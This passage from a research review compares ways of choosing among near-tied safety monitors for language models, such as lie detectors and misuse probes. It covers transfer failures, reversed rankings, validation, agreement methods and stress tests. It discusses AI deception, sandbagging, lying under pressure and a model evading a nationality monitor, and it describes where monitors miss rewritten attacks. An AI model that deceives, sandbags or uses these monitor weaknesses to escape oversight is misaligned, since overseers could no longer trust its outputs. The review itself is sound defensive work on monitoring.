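Fine-tuning on half the kinds of lie raised AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

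Detectors transferred better when the lies looked similar. Training on a model's false claim that it could not do a text-drawing task helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also hides an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no training on lies. As with sequence probability in the hallucination experiments, an untrained method can compete strongly with trained detectors when the data change.

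Hopkins and colleagues found that adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help detect new kinds. This seems to conflict with *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), in which Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. After Kumar added other styles to the training data, their average AUROCs were between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on.

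The two results are compatible if variety helps only with the feature that is varied. Kumar changed the style of the text, while Hopkins and colleagues changed the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. A team that expects its users to write in many styles can prepare for that fairly easily, but preparing for an unknown kind of lie is much harder.

Some changes in the input may not separate tied detectors. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on English lies perfectly distinguished lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and lied only when told to, so this is a much easier test than most of the others here.

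### Rankings that run backwards

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a detector has found a real difference between lies and honest answers but gives the honest answers higher scores. Probes for five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters averaged an AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples of the dataset they were trained on, but those trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. At 0.2, a probe ranks the honest answer above the lie in four out of five pairs, so reviewers would mostly receive honest answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the text and the five models only read it, so the probes were not tested on the models' own lies.

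Reversing the scores would give AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. But a team would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that it should reverse them, and the reversed probe would fail on role-play.

The two-feature monitor from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose that after release every hallucination is short and every sound answer is long. A monitor with w below 0.5 then scores every hallucination lower than every sound answer, so its AUROC is 0. The role-play answers were free conversation, while the sandbagging answers were multiple choice. Probes trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.99 or more even on the smallest model, which suggests the dataset has easy cues.

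A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B tested whether the reversal depended on which tokens the probe averages. A probe that averaged the whole answer gave a reversed ranking on sandbagging, with an AUROC of 0.221. A separate probe, trained on the same examples but averaging only the last four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.577, only slightly better than chance.

The next test replaced each answer with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice. This raised the first AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the second to 0.385. Pooling and format therefore both matter, but neither explains the whole reversal. The fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so format was not the only change.

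The cue is easier to identify in the denied-knowledge set of Liars' Bench. Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that treats every denial as a lie would flag 90% of the lies and 7% of the honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.07)/2, or about 0.92, without using any activations. A rule that gives denials the lowest scores would get 0.08. A probe's AUROC can therefore be close to either value just because of how the probe scores the words "I do not know".

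Al Zami and colleagues tested this by comparing only replies with identical wording, which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their four detectors scored between 0.167 and 0.919 on the full set, but between 0.686 and 0.721 on the identical replies. None of them beat the top 2.5% of 1,000 sets of random weights, which scored above about 0.733. Almost all of the divergence came from the wording, and the detector that looked best was mostly flagging denials, including honest ones.

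Changing the type of classifier did not fix the reversal that Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained five types on activations from two depths of Mistral-Small-24B, including one type that can use interactions between activations. All ten combinations scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denied knowledge. A probe trained on part of that dataset reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information. If all candidate detectors learn from the same unsuitable examples, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing more of them may not help.

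### Is deception one property?

In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model tells the truth. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions to state the opposite of the truth does not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may respond to the model departing from what its role calls for, and the other probe more to whether the statement is correct.

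In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates false statements from defied expectations. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be dishonest and paired this instruction with true and false statements. Because the user had asked for falsehoods, they labeled the true statements as lies. On these labels, a perfect detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of defied expectations would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they do not cleanly detect either. Whether a true statement can be a lie is debatable, and a team has to settle that before it can say which detector is right.

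Ordinary probes also did poorly when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. Their AUROC on these lies was 0.62, compared with 0.74 on the same model before chat training. Chat training may therefore make some lies harder for existing detectors to find.

Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them, so some weights do work broadly. They therefore do not conclude that every kind of lie needs its own detector. They also removed the broadly useful information from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still did well on their own kind of statement but fell close to chance on the others. A general probe and a narrow one can both pass an in-distribution test, and only data from another domain would tell them apart.

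The joint probe's success doesn't prove that deception is a single property either, because one set of weights can add up several narrower signals. Kumar found that probes using one direction in the activations reached AUROCs of only 0.61–0.80, while probes using five or more directions recovered the signal. Luikham compared the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission.

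Natarajan and colleagues' 16 targeted probes probably measure fewer than 16 distinct properties. Scores from the probes for exaggeration, evasion, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at between 0.84 and 0.97. Scores from the probe for made-up sources did not correlate closely with those from any other probe.

If deception covers even two properties, equally accurate detectors may each detect a different one. Suppose one detector responds to false statements and another to disobeyed instructions. On validation data where every instruction calls for honesty, every lie also disobeys an instruction, so both detectors get a perfect score. If a company then tells the model to hide a product recall and the model tells a customer about it anyway, only the disobedience detector flags the answer. Which detector is wrong depends on what the team wanted to catch.

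## Which measurements made before deployment predict the better monitor?

After deciding what its monitor should catch, a team can choose among the tied candidates by trusting the small differences in validation score, testing the candidates on datasets left out of training, running them on unlabelled traffic, or paying people to label a small part of that traffic. Some traffic is often available before release, because a team can replay old conversations through a new model, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

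### The best validation score

While building the misuse probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether choosing a probe by its validation score improves its test performance. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of false-alarm and miss rates. They then compared its test loss with that of the seed in the middle of the validation ranking. Every test set differed in some way from the training and validation data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding.

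Across the ten designs, the chosen seed's test loss was 0.008 lower on average than the middle seed's, but the median gain was only 0.003. Two designs account for about 70% of the total gain. Both had a loss of 0.076 with the middle seed, compared with 0.045 and 0.054 with the chosen seed. For a third design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the middle one (0.086 against 0.084).

The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one chosen by validation. Its loss was on average 0.021 below that of the median seed, so validation achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. This comparison slightly understates how well validation works, because the lowest of 100 test losses is partly luck. Kramár and colleagues think a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

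The choice of design mattered far more than the choice of seed. In the Gemini experiment, the gap in test loss between the best design and a linear probe that averages over tokens was over 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. This probably overstates the importance of design, because the linear probe may have been trained with settings tuned for larger probes. That apparently happened when the researchers repeated the experiment on open datasets. The best design beat their linear probe by 0.109 in AUROC, while picking the best seed in hindsight added 0.011, but the linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression had done in earlier work. The designs that led this comparison beat logistic regression by only about 0.03.

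They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The resulting probes improved less on the test sets than in validation. The researchers attribute part of the early progress to lucky seeds, another example of the winner's curse.

Three designs remained tied at the top, with test errors of 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues resampled their seeds many times, picked the best of 100 by validation loss each time, and counted how often one design beat another on the test sets. The third design beat the other two in 48% and 51% of the resamples. They still chose it for their further experiments, and rejected the design with the lowest error because its error bars were far wider. Avoiding wide error bars is a sensible way to guard against an unexpectedly bad result, but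 it isn't evidence that the chosen probe is better.

The designs also differed much more on particular kinds of attack than they did on average. On attacks that a language model had rewritten to look innocent, the three designs missed 23%, 28% and 42%, in the same order as above. On known jailbreaks they missed 3.6%, 11.3% and 2.4%. The chosen design was the worst of the three on the rewritten attacks and the best on the known jailbreaks. A team that knows which kind of attack worries it more has a much better reason to choose a design than a 0.14-point difference in the average.

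Separate scores for each kind of case are only useful if the validation set has enough examples of each kind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes image classifiers that researchers selected using very few examples of the rarest group, in one case only two. The validation scores were all too high, and on a hair-colour task the setting with the best validation score was not the best on the test data. With two examples, a search over many settings will eventually find one that gets both right by chance.

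### Holding out whole datasets

If ordinary validation data are too much like the training data, an obvious remedy is to validate on something different. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out three ways to choose a configuration when the training data come from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches:

- Pooled validation sets aside part of every training domain and picks the configuration that scores best on all these parts together. It assumes that new data will resemble the training data.
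- Leave-one-domain-out trains each configuration several times, leaving out a different domain each time, and averages the scores on the domains left out. The winning configuration then gets a final training run on all of them. This assumes that the next domain will differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Test-domain selection uses labelled examples from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a fair way to run a benchmark, but it gives a rough idea of how much better selection could do.

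They compared the three on seven sets of images, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy on new domains for networks trained in the ordinary way. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

| Selection method | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
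| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Leave-one-domain-out did worse than pooled validation, as it did with all eight other training methods tested. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets it is under one point. Colored MNIST has only three domains. With one reserved for the final test and another left out for selection, each network trains on a single domain, which is a poor guide to what it would learn from two. This method therefore probably won't help a team with few datasets much.

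Leave-one-domain-out also ranks configurations, not finished monitors. The team deploys a new probe trained on all the data, and even with the same seed, that probe may behave differently from the ones in the earlier runs. To compare finished probes, a team has to keep at least one dataset out of training permanently.

Studies of safety monitors have so far used the method mainly to show how much ordinary validation overestimates performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied it to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did the same with 29 datasets and several probe designs for Llama-3.1-8B. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on unseen datasets (averaged over the seven that contain both harmless and malicious prompts), compared with 0.998 in-distribution. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a similar gap of several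 points for prompt-injection detectors, which look for instructions hidden in a document.

*Latent Undertow* attributes the drop to training data in which malicious intent correlates with surface features of particular datasets, so the probes learn a mixture of the two. Some unseen datasets may share more of those features than others, so a team should test all its candidate monitors on the same unseen datasets.

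The unseen dataset also has to differ from the training data in the way that deployment data will. Stacey and colleagues' mean-token and last-token probes, for example, tied on unseen datasets and performed differently only when the task changed. A team that expects its monitor to face new tasks should therefore keep one task out of training and test on it.

An unseen dataset becomes a less reliable test if the team keeps using it to choose monitors. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that selecting on a test domain leaks information about it, and recommends using several test domains because fitting them all by accident is harder. A team that used one unseen dataset to choose among 3,600 candidates would face the winner's curse again. It would do better to narrow the field first and keep another dataset for a final check.

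### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, but unlabelled traffic is often plentiful. Two findings about image classifiers suggest a way to use it.

The first is accuracy on the line, a pattern that can mislead, as noted earlier. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted thousands of models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data. The points often fell on a nearly straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models tested on a new version of the same image collection, the line explained 99.5% of the variance. Models of very different types and sizes, including logistic regression, lay on it.

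Drawing this line takes labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without them. They took pairs of neural networks and measured how often the two gave the same answer, first on familiar data and then on new data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed one too, with almost the same slope and height. The method has four steps:

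1. Run all the candidates on the validation data and on the unlabelled new data.
2. Calculate how often each pair agrees on each.
3. Transform the agreement rates and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the fit is good, use the line to convert each candidate's validation accuracy into a prediction for the new data.

The transformation, called the probit, turns a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 95% becomes 1.645. On the image collection above, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and a constant of −0.205. For a model with 95% validation accuracy, the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to 88.6% accuracy. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted with labels gives 87.9%, so the prediction is off by 0.7 points.

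The method can also show when validation accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new data. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the new data come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Agreement did not follow a line there either, so a team without labels from the new hospital would have known not to rely on validation accuracy.

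This method may be unreliable for probes. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched only for neural networks. For logistic regression and other linear models, agreement could follow a different line from accuracy, which would give wrong predictions.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives a more hopeful result for linear classifiers trained on the activations of a large image model, which are much like linear probes. The accuracy and agreement lines matched when the classifiers started from different random weights. When the classifiers differed only in the order of the training examples or in which examples they saw, they agreed too often on new data, and the predicted accuracy was too high. On distorted images, the predictions had an average error of 15% with random starting weights, 37% with shuffled examples and 36% with different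 subsets. But these classifiers were trained for only a limited number of passes over the data. Linear probes trained to convergence are nearly identical whatever their seed, so they might not disagree enough for the method to work.

None of these tests used safety monitors, which rarely encounter bad cases. If 99.7% of traffic is harmless and easy to recognise, any two reasonable monitors will agree on nearly all of it, even if they disagree on the rest. Agreement might be more informative if the team measures it on a sample with more suspicious cases.

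### Why the line does not break a tie

Even a perfect line would do little to help choose among tied monitors. In its simplest form, the method applies the same line to every candidate, so it ranks them in the same order as their validation scores. On the agreement line above, the predictions for models with 95.0% and 95.1% validation accuracy differ by only 0.16 points.

Small departures from the line can easily hide a gap like that. Suppose candidates' validation accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their accuracies on new data depart from the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the line has a slope of 1, the correlation between the two accuracies is 5/√(5² + 1²), or 0.98. In a tied group whose validation accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the departures are still as large, so the correlation falls to 0.1/√(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.10.

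A team can learn almost nothing about the top ten models from a published correlation across hundreds of good and bad ones. The correlation is mainly useful for checking whether the team was right to discard the candidates with clearly lower scores.

### When a lower validation score is better

Sometimes it was wrong to discard models with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten image networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to fixed activations. They used ten seeds and stopped after one to ten passes over the data. In nearly all cases, further training slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals seen in training and lowered it on the new one.

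The pattern was much clearer among classifiers trained in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the group. These classifiers had a wider range of validation scores. As validation accuracy rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell. The best classifier for the new hospital was not among those with the highest validation scores.

Teney and colleagues explain why earlier studies had missed this inverse pattern. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers with all ten passes, and put the ten networks on one plot, the falling trend disappeared. The plot showed a narrow vertical band of models with similar validation scores and very different results on the new hospital. Anyone who saw only that band would conclude that the models were tied and that their different results on the new hospital were due to chance. The researchers found inverse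 patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

It is hard to know how often a lower-scoring model is the better one. Teney and colleagues looked for counterexamples, so their results do not show that lower-scoring models are usually better, and in most of Miller and colleagues' experiments such models were clearly worse. But a team with another way to test its candidates should probably include a few that fall just outside the tie margin, including probes from earlier in training. Untrained sequence probability was one such candidate in the hallucination experiments.

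### Labelling the disagreements

A few labels from the new data can show which of two monitors is better, even when thousands of validation labels can't. The team needs to label only the cases where the two disagree, because, as in McNemar's test, the other cases don't affect the difference in accuracy between the monitors.

Suppose monitors A and B disagree on 5% of traffic, which the team can measure without any labels. People label 100 of these disagreements, picked at random, and A is right on 65 and B on 35. A's lead in accuracy is then 0.05 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. By a sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the monitors were equally accurate. The 95% range for the lead is roughly 0.6 to 2.4 points.

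If the team labeled random cases instead, only one in 20 would be a disagreement, so it would need about 2,000 labels to get the same evidence as from 100 labeled disagreements. Labeling only disagreements saves even more labels at strict thresholds. If each monitor flags 0.1% of traffic, they can disagree on at most 0.2% of it, so finding 100 disagreements by random sampling would take at least 50,000 labels.

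Accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare, though. Suppose only A raised a flag in 40 of the 100 disagreements, and 10 of those cases were bad. Only B raised a flag in the other 60, and 5 of those were bad. A is still right on 65 (10 + 55). A is better on false alarms, since it raised 30 that B avoided, while B raised 55 that A avoided. But A caught only 10 bad cases that B missed, and B caught 5 that A missed. Two monitors equally good at catching bad cases would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

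The team can avoid most of this difficulty by first adjusting the thresholds so that both monitors flag the same share of traffic. This adjustment also needs no labels. Whichever monitor then catches more bad cases must raise fewer false alarms, by the same number.

Labelling only the cases where the monitors disagree cannot show whether either monitor is good enough, because the labellers never see the bad cases that both miss. The team still needs a separate sample to estimate the miss rate. The disputed cases are also likely to be hard for people to judge, and random labelling mistakes make the better monitor's lead look smaller than it is.

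### Choosing among many candidates with few labels

With more than two candidates, it is less obvious which cases to label. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested several strategies on 26 image and text tasks with over 3,500 models in total. After each new label, they used each strategy to pick the model that looked best so far and recorded how far its accuracy fell short of the true best model's. They then added up these shortfalls over the first 100 labels.

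One simple strategy is to always label the case on which the candidates disagree most. On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, its total shortfall was 13.3 points, compared with 140.9 for random labelling, or an average of 0.13 points instead of 1.4. But on the tissue images it did much worse than random labelling, with a total of 311.6 against 175.2. Over all 26 tasks, it beat random labelling on only 12.

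This is consistent with the example of two monitors, where people labelled a random sample of the disagreements, which is fair to both monitors. The most divisive cases are not a random sample, so some candidates may happen to do unusually well or badly on them.

Kay and colleagues' own method, CODA, first uses the candidates' combined vote as a provisional answer for every case to estimate what kinds of mistake each candidate makes. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that each candidate is the best. It then selects the case whose label is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, updates the estimates with that label and repeats. CODA beat random labelling on 22 of the 26 tasks. More than half the time, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels.

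Its failures are a concern for safety monitors because they occurred on two-class tasks where one class was much more common than the other. On CivilComments, it did 2.3 times worse than random labelling. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, it did six times worse and at one point chose a model that gives the same answer to everything. Accuracy was a bad target there anyway, since the most accurate model on CivilComments was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one, which would make it a poor monitor.

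Starting from the combined vote is another risk when the candidates are tied. If most of them rely on the same surface cue, the vote will follow that cue, and the few candidates that don't rely on it will look worse until enough labels come in. A team with ten finalists could instead label a random sample of the cases on which any of the finalists disagree. This takes more labels than CODA needs at its best, but it compares every pair of candidates fairly and does not assume that the majority is right.

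## How should a stress test be built to separate tied monitors?

Labelling the cases where monitors disagree helps only if the traffic already contains the kind of case that worries the team. If it doesn't, the team can create such cases in a stress test, an evaluation on inputs designed to check a requirement that in-distribution validation leaves out. The team first has to decide what that requirement is.

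### Start with a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) describes trust in an AI model as trust that some written or unwritten contract will hold. D'Amour and colleagues borrow the term "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model must behave, which a test could prove wrong. Ordinary validation checks one contract, that a monitor will keep its average score on new data from the same source. Tied monitors all satisfy this contract, so the team needs another one to separate them.

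A stress test needs a more specific requirement than "the monitor should be robust," which is too vague for a monitor to fail. For a hallucination detector, the requirement might be that, at a threshold that flags 1% of sound answers, it misses at most 20% of hallucinations, whatever the length of the answer. A detector that missed 45% of hallucinations in short answers at that threshold would clearly fail.

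D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 networks trained to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks used three designs and five random seeds, and all had similar scores on ordinary test data. For some uses, the predictions should depend on the patient's body and not on hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff order blood tests. The researchers therefore shifted all the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed were affected to different degrees, and their predictions mostly flipped at different points in patients' records. Another network, trained without the times, scored just as well on the ordinary data, so the times were not necessary for those scores.

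### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as topic or answer length, and scores each part separately. Suppose two hallucination detectors each flag 1% of sound answers, both long and short:

| Hallucinations in | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 long answers | 45 (15%) | 15 (5%) |
| 100 short answers | 15 (15%) | 45 (45%) |
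| All 400 | 60 (15%) | 60 (15%) |

The two monitors are tied overall, but B breaks the contract. This kind of test needs no new data, but its results are noisy for small groups. If the test set had only 20 hallucinations in short answers and a monitor missed 3 of them, its true miss rate on short answers could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

In a shifted test, the inputs differ from the training data in a specified way. Suppose a team trained its detectors on answers to questions, and the company is about to launch a tool that summarises customers' documents. The contract could require an AUROC of at least 0.80 on those summaries. The team would collect and label a few hundred summaries, then score every candidate on them. The shift should be about as large as the real one, since rankings under a small shift may not hold under a large one, as Stacey and colleagues found. If a monitor doesn't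 meet the contract, the team won't know why, because summaries differ from answers in length, topic and the kinds of error they contain.

A contrastive test can narrow down the cause by checking how the monitor's score changes between matched examples that differ in one respect. The verdict should reverse if the difference reverses the label and stay the same if the difference should not affect the label, as when someone only rewords an answer. The team can check the second case without any labels.

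### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right about 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. When the researchers negated some of these statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

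A probe that ignored the "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be around 18%. The actual probes seem to have responded to the negation, but not nearly enough. When Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

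Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could have learned instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that learned any of these would have scored well on the original data. Each property could be the basis for another contrastive test, but some of these tests would be hard to build. For example, separating truth from common belief requires statements that few people believe but that the labellers are sure are true. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can rule out all the alternatives and still label the statements correctly.

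Later probes handle simple statements better. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduced a classifier, built partly in response to this failure, that reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable language models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. A negation test may therefore no longer separate the best candidates.

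### Three lie detectors and a conspiracy theorist

A change of prompt separated three newer probes that had nearly tied. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had language models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. At first, each false answer came after the character's prompt and each true answer after an ordinary assistant prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. For the stress test, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt. These were the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

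| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Conversations that end by asking the model whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The low score of 0.328 might only reflect unnatural text, because the model would not normally give the true answer while playing the character. To check this, the researchers also put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The same probe scored 0.991 there.

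They suggest instead that the probes partly track whether an answer is likely or follows instructions. To test this, they told the model to answer in square brackets and asked for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. All three probes scored below 0.15, so they nearly always rated the false answer as more honest. This can't fully explain the 0.328, because the other two probes did just as badly on the bracket test but still did well with the characters.

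### Format or purpose?

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied a similar design to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so a probe can succeed by learning the format.

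Devbunova added the two missing combinations. For evaluation prompts without the benchmark format, she took the opening lines of dialogues from a test set. For deployment prompts with that format, she had a language model rewrite chat prompts as benchmark questions. She then trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The table shows how often each probe, reading layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, classified a prompt as evaluation:

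| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat prompts. Rewriting the chat prompts in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect on the probe's output.

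In her first version of the rewritten prompts, the rewriting model had sometimes filled in answers, a mistake another team could easily make. The usual probe classified only 55–70% of those multiple-choice prompts as evaluation, but 94–95% after she removed the answers. This accidental difference between matched examples had hidden much of the effect, so it helps to read a sample of them before trusting the scores.

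Paired training removed the confusion between format and purpose on these four datasets, but Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out examples from the same four, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, even though they come from tests. A team that wants to use the second probe should check it on evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources.

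### Which tests can break a tie?

A test can help a team choose only if the monitors score differently on it. On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of the nine earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tried scored below 0.4 on the bracket test, and the ninth had reversed scores on two of the other four tests. These results are a good reason to be wary of all nine probes, but they don't help much in choosing one.

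The differences also have to be larger than the noise. In the character test, the gap between 0.901 and 0.328 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.901 and 0.885 is less clear. With about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, each average has a standard error of about 0.006, and a different choice of characters might have reversed the order.

The difference the test introduces should also occur in deployment, because a test for something that will never happen could eliminate the best monitor. Few users will ask for sums in square brackets, but many will give instructions that conflict with an honest answer, so the team should test its candidates on realistic examples of such instructions.

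Finally, the test should not have influenced training or earlier choices. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so its score of 1.000 on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters.

One test can't replace the others, since the copies of BERT that did well on one often did no better than average on another. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building tests around the requirements of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks. Different monitors will often do best on different tests, so a team should set a pass mark for each contract before it sees any scores. Otherwise it may give the most weight to whichever test the monitor it prefers passed.

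### How a team uses up a stress test

Suppose a contrastive test has 200 pairs, and a monitor would get 70% of such pairs right in the long run. The team makes 20 small changes to the monitor, one after another, and keeps a change only if the test score goes up. Each change redraws the monitor's results on 20 random pairs, with the same 70% chance of getting each right, so none of the changes makes the monitor any better.

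On average, the score will still climb from 70% to about 78%, because the team keeps the lucky changes and discards the unlucky ones. On 200 new pairs, the final monitor would get about 70% right again. If the team had tested a rival monitor with a true rate of 74% only once, it would probably choose the worse monitor. The team never compared many candidates at once, and each decision looked reasonable.

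Training on the failures makes the test lose its value even faster. If a monitor fails on negation and the team adds negated statements to its training data, a better score on negation no longer shows that the monitor can handle changes it wasn't trained on.

The team can still use the contract to write new pairs for the final comparison. If those pairs lead to more changes, the team will need another set.

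### What counts as deception?

This assumes that the team can label the test cases, which is often the hardest part for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the clear examples they need.

The concern here is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. The system must act because of the effect it expects on the other party's beliefs, and would act differently if it expected another reaction, so a false statement alone is not enough. A poker player who bluffs meets this standard, but a stick insect doesn't, although it fools predators. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to classify, because it may understand that its owner will draw the wrong conclusion, or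 it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

The same question arises when researchers train a language model to assess loan applications. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learns to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of wording. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

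### Why instructed lies are a poor substitute

Researchers often get a model to lie by telling it to, or by giving it a role that calls for lying. Smith and colleagues doubt that this always involves an intention to deceive, because the model may treat the prompt as a request for fiction. In one test they describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. The model's answer included stage directions, among them a description of its own posture. When asked who would write a prompt like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider trading test used in many deception studies also gives the model an elaborate role, as a trading bot called Alpha.

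A wrong answer under pressure isn't necessarily an attempt to mislead the user. In one test, a user says that the right answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would have defeated any attempt to mislead them.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen through a good deal of questioning. If it had come to believe the prompt, this claim was honest. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the act if asked.

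Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of this by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This gives them a clear label, but a monitor that correctly recognises role-play as harmless fiction will fail their test. A team has to decide whether it wants its monitor to flag role-play.

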